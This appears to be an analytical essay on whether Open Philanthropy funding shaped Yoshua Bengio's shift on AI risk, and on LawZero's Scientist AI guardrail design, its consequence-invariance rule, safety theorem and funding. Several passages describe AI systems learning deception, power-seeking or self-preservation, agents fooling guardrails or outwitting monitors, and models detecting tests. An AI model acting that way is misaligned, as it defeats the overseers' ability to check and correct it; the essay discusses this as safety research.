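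Brownell had also asked Bengio what effect, if any, "TESCREAList" thinking had had on his views. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined this hostile label for a group of philosophies that includes effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which favors using technology to go beyond the limits of the human body. Bengio did not directly answer the question in his statement. He may have disliked the label, lacked time for a long reply, or been unsure of the answer. A person can learn a lot from a movement without being affiliated with it. Whatever one calls Russell and Krueger's philosophy, Bengio had learned a lot from them.

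Brownell doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute a grant for AI safety research in 2017. This is an odd omission in an article about such links, because the grant is the one that involves him most directly. Since the article leaves it out, his reply can't count as a denial that the grant influenced him.

Even proof that the grant influenced Bengio would not settle whether he is right. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, complained that critics attribute his own concern about AI to reading too much science fiction, which he found frustrating and unpersuasive. Bengio agreed that one has to go through the arguments against precaution one by one, although he thought this was not very effective. Yet he also explains disagreement by motive when he suggests that researchers stay calm because they want to feel good about their work. That may be true of many of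 them, as he says it was of him. But Brownell's critics make the same kind of argument about funding, and anyone who accepts one argument should be willing to consider the other.

### What a change of mind might have cost

One can also ask how expensive the grant would have been as a way of changing Bengio's mind. If it raised the probability of the 2023 shift by some amount, then:

cost per expected shift = cost of the grant ÷ rise in probability

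The rises in this table are invented:

| Rise in the chance of the shift | Using the whole grant ($2.4 million) | Using only Bengio's part ($1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $240 million | $160 million |
| 5 percentage points | $48 million | $32 million |
| 10 percentage points | $24 million | $16 million |

In the first row, each grant raises one eminent scientist's chance of changing his mind by one percentage point. A funder who made 100 such grants would spend $240 million and could expect one additional change of mind. The actual grant to Mila was $2.4 million.

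These figures make the grant look expensive because they count its whole cost against a result the funder wasn't trying to buy. Open Philanthropy also got several years of research and perhaps some trained students. If those alone were worth $2.4 million, any effect on Bengio came at no extra cost. The formula also leaves out timing. If Bengio was certain to change his mind eventually and the grant only made this happen three months sooner, the rise in probability is zero and the formula's result is undefined, although three months of Bengio's time in 2023 may have been quite valuable. If the grant instead delayed him by making him complacent, the rise is negative.

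No data can show which row is right. Bengio got the grant, and we can't observe what he would have done without it. To detect a rise from, say, 60 to 65 percent with reasonable reliability, an experimenter would need about 1,500 professors with grants and another 1,500 without, assigned at random. There aren't 3,000 people like Bengio, and funders don't choose professors at random. The few available comparisons, with Hinton, LeCun and Sutton, could not distinguish a rise of 5 points from no rise or from a rise of 20.

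Better records would narrow the range a little. If they showed that the grant had paid three of the people Bengio thanked in 2023, 5 points would seem more reasonable than 1. If they showed that it had paid none of them and that the yearly conversations had never happened, even 1 point might be too high. But a complete list of salaries and meetings would still cover only what happened with the grant. Anyone, including Bengio, would have to guess how he would have spent the spring of 2023 without it, though he could guess better than anyone else.

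## Bengio's safety work since 2023 and who has paid for it

Even if the 2017 grant didn't change any of Bengio's beliefs, it could have helped him act on them. If so, some of the people or research it supported should appear in his later work.

### The safety report and LawZero

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which collects evidence about what advanced AI can do and its risks. The second edition came out in February 2026. Colleagues who knew the safety literature might have made the job easier for him, but a chair also needs standing among scientists and governments, which Bengio had long before 2017.

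Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, apart from policy questions, he spends basically all his time on a design he calls Scientist AI. He is developing it at LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025, which started inside Mila, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that the work has raised his optimism "by a big margin" in a year, though he admits that few others who worry about catastrophic risk share it.

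### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Today's language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make them give answers that people like. Bengio thinks both stages can produce goals that nobody chose. A system that imitates people may pick up their drive to preserve themselves, and a system trained to get results may learn to deceive people or gain power because doing so helps it succeed.

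Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but LawZero would first sort it into two kinds of statement. Most would become records of what someone said, such as "this author wrote that the Earth is flat", with the date and source where known. A much smaller part would be established facts, such as proven theorems, the output of computer programs and scientific measurements. Engineers could classify a whole database at once instead of judging each statement.

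The model would then learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. The target is what statisticians call a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability one should assign after starting from a reasonable first guess and taking all the data into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that a new drug works. Its maker would say that it works with 95 percent probability if it does and 80 percent if it doesn't. Once the company has said so, the probability becomes:

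P(works | company says so) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

The announcement raised the probability by only four points, because the company would probably have said the same thing anyway. A system that imitates press releases would repeat that the drug works.

There are few established facts about politics or psychology, so the model has to apply what it learned from other subjects. Whenever it tries to explain why someone made a claim, training makes it consider whether the claim is true, along with other explanations such as the speaker's motives. A component called the Explainer proposes these explanations in ordinary language, and the model assigns each a probability. The established facts mainly teach the model the difference between "someone said X" and "X is true", so that people can later ask it whether X is true.

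Bengio also wants to keep the model from being rewarded for influencing the world. If developers rewarded it for accurate predictions about the future, it could score well by making the future easier to predict. He therefore proposes to judge it only by how well it explains a fixed set of past data, an approach he calls *consequence invariance*. Developers could not even choose between two saved versions of the model by checking which one predicted better after release.

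Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the model's predictions. Let b(z) be the model's push when the number is at z, with positive values meaning up. A fully invariant model must satisfy:

b(−z) = −b(z)

If it pushes up at 3, it must push down equally hard at −3. It therefore can't steer the number toward 5 from every starting point, since that would mean pushing up at both 3 and −3. It could still steer toward zero, because pushing down at 3 and up at −3 satisfies the rule. The paper also requires only the training process to be invariant, because a partly trained model will almost certainly break the rule.

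### From guardrail to agent

The first planned use is as a *guardrail*, a check on what other AI systems do. Before an AI agent sends an email or runs a program, the guardrail would estimate how likely the action is to cause a specified harm. If the risk were too high, it would block the action. The model could check its own answers in the same way, by comparing the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it:

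Δ = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

Here logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, a rise in probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 counts for about as much as a rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 11. The first rise gives a Δ of about 2.3, so if people had set the limit at 1, the system would give no answer. Bengio thinks society should choose the limit.

LawZero hopes to later build an agent from the same model. A program around the model would use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then choose an action. The danger is that a capable agent could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. Bengio proposes using one neural network for both the agent and the guardrail, and training it so that the agent avoids cases where the guardrail is uncertain. The July 2026 paper makes a safety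 argument only for the predictor and does not cover this agent.

### How strong the guarantee is

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in the spring of 2026, Bengio promised a theory paper that would let people check his mathematics, and he published it that July. He and his co-authors call a predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail, releasing its answers would raise the chance of a chosen harm above a set limit. Their main result is:

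P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is defined by a thought experiment in which a vast number of randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how far each is from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If R were one in 1,000, the same C would give a limit of 1, which doesn't rule out any probability.

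The theorem follows in a few lines once one accepts that C is finite, so the argument depends on how small C and R are. The paper offers reasons why both should be small but no way to calculate either in practice. Its main reason is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot seriously harms the mental health of 100 users, and to do so it has to get 100 dangerous messages to each of them past the guardrail. If 1 percent of predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be:

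0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1 percent is illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the 10^−20,000 figure does depend on it. A predictor that has wrongly learned that flattery never harms anyone might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one error, so the share of dangerous predictors could be closer to 1 percent. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but it doesn't show how often one wrong belief would produce the coordinated pattern. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established a small R for any specific scenario.

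The paper suggests that researchers test the claim that R is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. If they found a lot, the claim would be wrong, but finding none would prove little because the dangerous ones might be hard to find.

Bengio had sounded more certain in the spring, when he described the level of safety he was proposing as "99.999% basically", though he was speaking only of deceptive behavior. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm or who remove the guardrail. Bengio now thinks an AI-backed dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent the latter. LawZero's board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is partly meant to keep the work from becoming what Bengio calls "a tool of domination".

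### Whether it would come in time, and at what cost

Bengio told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that an agent built this way might take "more years than months". AI companies are building ordinary agents now, but Bengio says LawZero can deliver something useful at each stage. A rough guardrail might lack the mathematical guarantee but still reduce the danger, which would leave more time for the full version. That seems sensible, but the guardrail has to be built first, and the July paper sets out requirements for sorting the data without providing a finished method.

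Wiblin also raised the issue of computing power, since a company that trained a separate Scientist AI as capable as its agent would need about twice as much. Bengio thinks a guardrail could need less because it only has to predict harm. But he objects to the small monitors that companies use today partly because a smarter agent could outwit them. A specialized guardrail might avoid this problem, but someone would have to show that experimentally.

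The full guarantee also requires training a model from scratch, which Bengio estimates would cost billions at full scale. LawZero plans to start with models of fewer than 10 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain larger existing models toward honesty, which is much cheaper but loses the guarantee. When LawZero's researchers retrained freely available models on almost anything, most scored worse on standard tests, probably because the original developers had tuned them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether Bengio's method itself makes a model less capable.

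Bengio expects Scientist AI to reason better than current systems, and so to be more capable as well as safer. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were true. Bengio replied that they were too absorbed in competing with one another, and that he hadn't published the mathematics yet. He published it in July.

Some safety researchers would rather improve the methods companies already use. Wiblin gave a rough example of their reasoning. If patching current systems cut the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 10, that would be worth four times as much as a perfect method that cut it from 10 percent to zero. Bengio answered that the world should try both, and that his approach would cost a fraction of what companies spend. The example also assumes that the patches work, which he doubts because advanced systems can now often detect when someone is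 testing them.

### Where the ideas came from

Bengio told Goldman that in early 2023 he had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". That is evidence against the idea that safety research under the grant had given him a head start. Most of the grant's four years of work was over by then, and he could recall nothing in it that looked like a solution. In the spring of 2026, he said his first intuitions about Scientist AI had come almost two years earlier, in about 2024, presumably three years after the grant ended.

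The design owes much more to his long effort to make neural networks reason. The July paper describes the model's quick estimates as "system 1" and the Explainer's step-by-step arguments as "system 2", the same distinction he drew on in *The Consciousness Prior*. The Explainer's small set of statements about a question resembles the few linked concepts in that 2017 paper. He also draws on his work on cause and effect, as he hopes that a model that learns causes will cope better when the world changes.

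There is a weak case for crediting the grant with Scientist AI, since *The Consciousness Prior* acknowledges Open Philanthropy, but Bengio would probably have developed these ideas without it. The July paper does not cite *The Consciousness Prior* or the 2019 paper on learning cause and effect. It cites more recent work on the methods needed, including research on generative flow networks.

Bengio's group took its safety arguments largely from people outside Mila, including Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom. Earlier researchers had studied "oracles", powerful systems confined to answering questions, and the group credits one such proposal as an inspiration. It proposes training a system that never develops preferences, so that there is no need to contain one that has them.

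Among the Mila safety papers from the years of the grant, Krueger's 2020 paper on hidden incentives is the closest to Bengio's design. It showed that the way developers select among agents can lead the agents to pursue future rewards. Bengio's rule against choosing between saved models by how well they predict after release guards against the same kind of problem. If Bengio got the idea from Krueger, and the grant paid for some of Krueger's time, the grant contributed something to the design. But Krueger's paper named no funder, and the July paper doesn't cite it. Bengio could also have reached the rule on his own by thinking carefully about how training selects models.

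### Who does the work

BetaKit reports that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila. Those connections could be anything from a doctorate in 2019 to an affiliation in 2025, so they don't show that the grant funded any of these researchers. A student who started a PhD on the grant in 2017 would probably have finished at least two years before LawZero existed.

The July paper has 16 authors. Ten list LawZero as an affiliation, and three of those ten, including Bengio, also list Mila. None of the 16 is Krueger, Pineau or Precup. The training method works by removing inconsistencies among the model's beliefs. The second author, Oliver Richardson, seems to have brought this central idea from elsewhere, since the paper cites work on it that he completed at Cornell University in 2024. The grant could still have once paid another author's salary, but nothing in the paper suggests that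 it did.

Krueger returned to Mila as a faculty member in November 2024. Mila describes his work as focused on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He was worried about AI long before the grant, though his return looks like the talent pipeline Open Philanthropy had hoped for. The grant might deserve some credit if it kept him in research when he would otherwise have left, but there is no evidence that it did.

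### What Open Philanthropy paid for later

Open Philanthropy gave more money to Bengio's institutions after 2017:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mila | $237,931 | Research on AI consciousness |
| Probably 2021 | Université de Montréal | $210,552 | The same consciousness project |
| Not given | Mila | $50,000 | Workshop on human-level AI |
| Not given, probably about 2024 | Mila | $2 million over two years | AI safety research |
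| By January 2026 | LawZero | Not given | Support for LawZero |

Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* lists the university's share of the consciousness project. The first four grants total about $2.5 million, slightly more than the 2017 grant.

The date of the $2 million grant matters because money awarded in 2022 could have contributed to the 2023 shift, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures gives one. Open Philanthropy's website displayed the grant beside one for prizes at a 2024 AI safety competition, which suggests but doesn't prove that it dates from roughly the same period. Both funders' entries use the name that Open Philanthropy gave up in November 2025, so the grant was probably awarded before then. It provided $1 million a year, compared with $600,000 a year from the original grant.

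Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has also supported LawZero. Goldman names it as a backer, and Bengio and his co-authors thank it in the July paper, but neither Goldman nor the paper says how much it gave. Bengio and his co-authors also thank the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, a British government research agency and several other organizations. They thank three of the four funders that Bengio thanked in *The Consciousness Prior* in 2017, namely Coefficient Giving and two Canadian science funders.

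LawZero had US$30 million when it launched, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, which is about the same amount if it means Canadian dollars. LawZero announced that a later Gates Foundation grant brought the total above US$35 million, and Bengio still put the total at about $35 million in spring 2026.

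Governments have since promised much more. On September 16, 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, probably a little over US$200 million. LawZero plans to use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026). It may not receive the whole sum, and even C$300 million would fall well short of the billions that Bengio thinks a full-scale model would cost.

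### What money after 2023 could and could not do

The money LawZero has received since 2025 came too late to cause Bengio's 2023 shift. The hope of a future gift could in principle have influenced him, but LawZero was still two years away and he has described no such hope.

Later funding could still make Bengio's turn to AI risk matter more. As a professor, Bengio can write essays, testify and supervise a few students, but LawZero can pay engineers to build the system he has in mind. Early gifts may have been especially valuable because they paid for staff before LawZero had much to show. An invented figure illustrates the possible effect: if Coefficient Giving provided $5 million of the $30 million LawZero had at launch, LawZero would have started with a sixth less money without that gift or a replacement. It might then have taken a few months longer to produce results it could show to governments.

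Some of this might count in favor of the 2017 grant if it had led to the later ones. Open Philanthropy already knew Bengio and Mila, which must have made it easier to fund them again. But by 2025 Bengio was the best-known scientist working on AI risk, which Open Philanthropy had worried about for a decade, so it would have had good reason to support LawZero even if it had never funded Mila.
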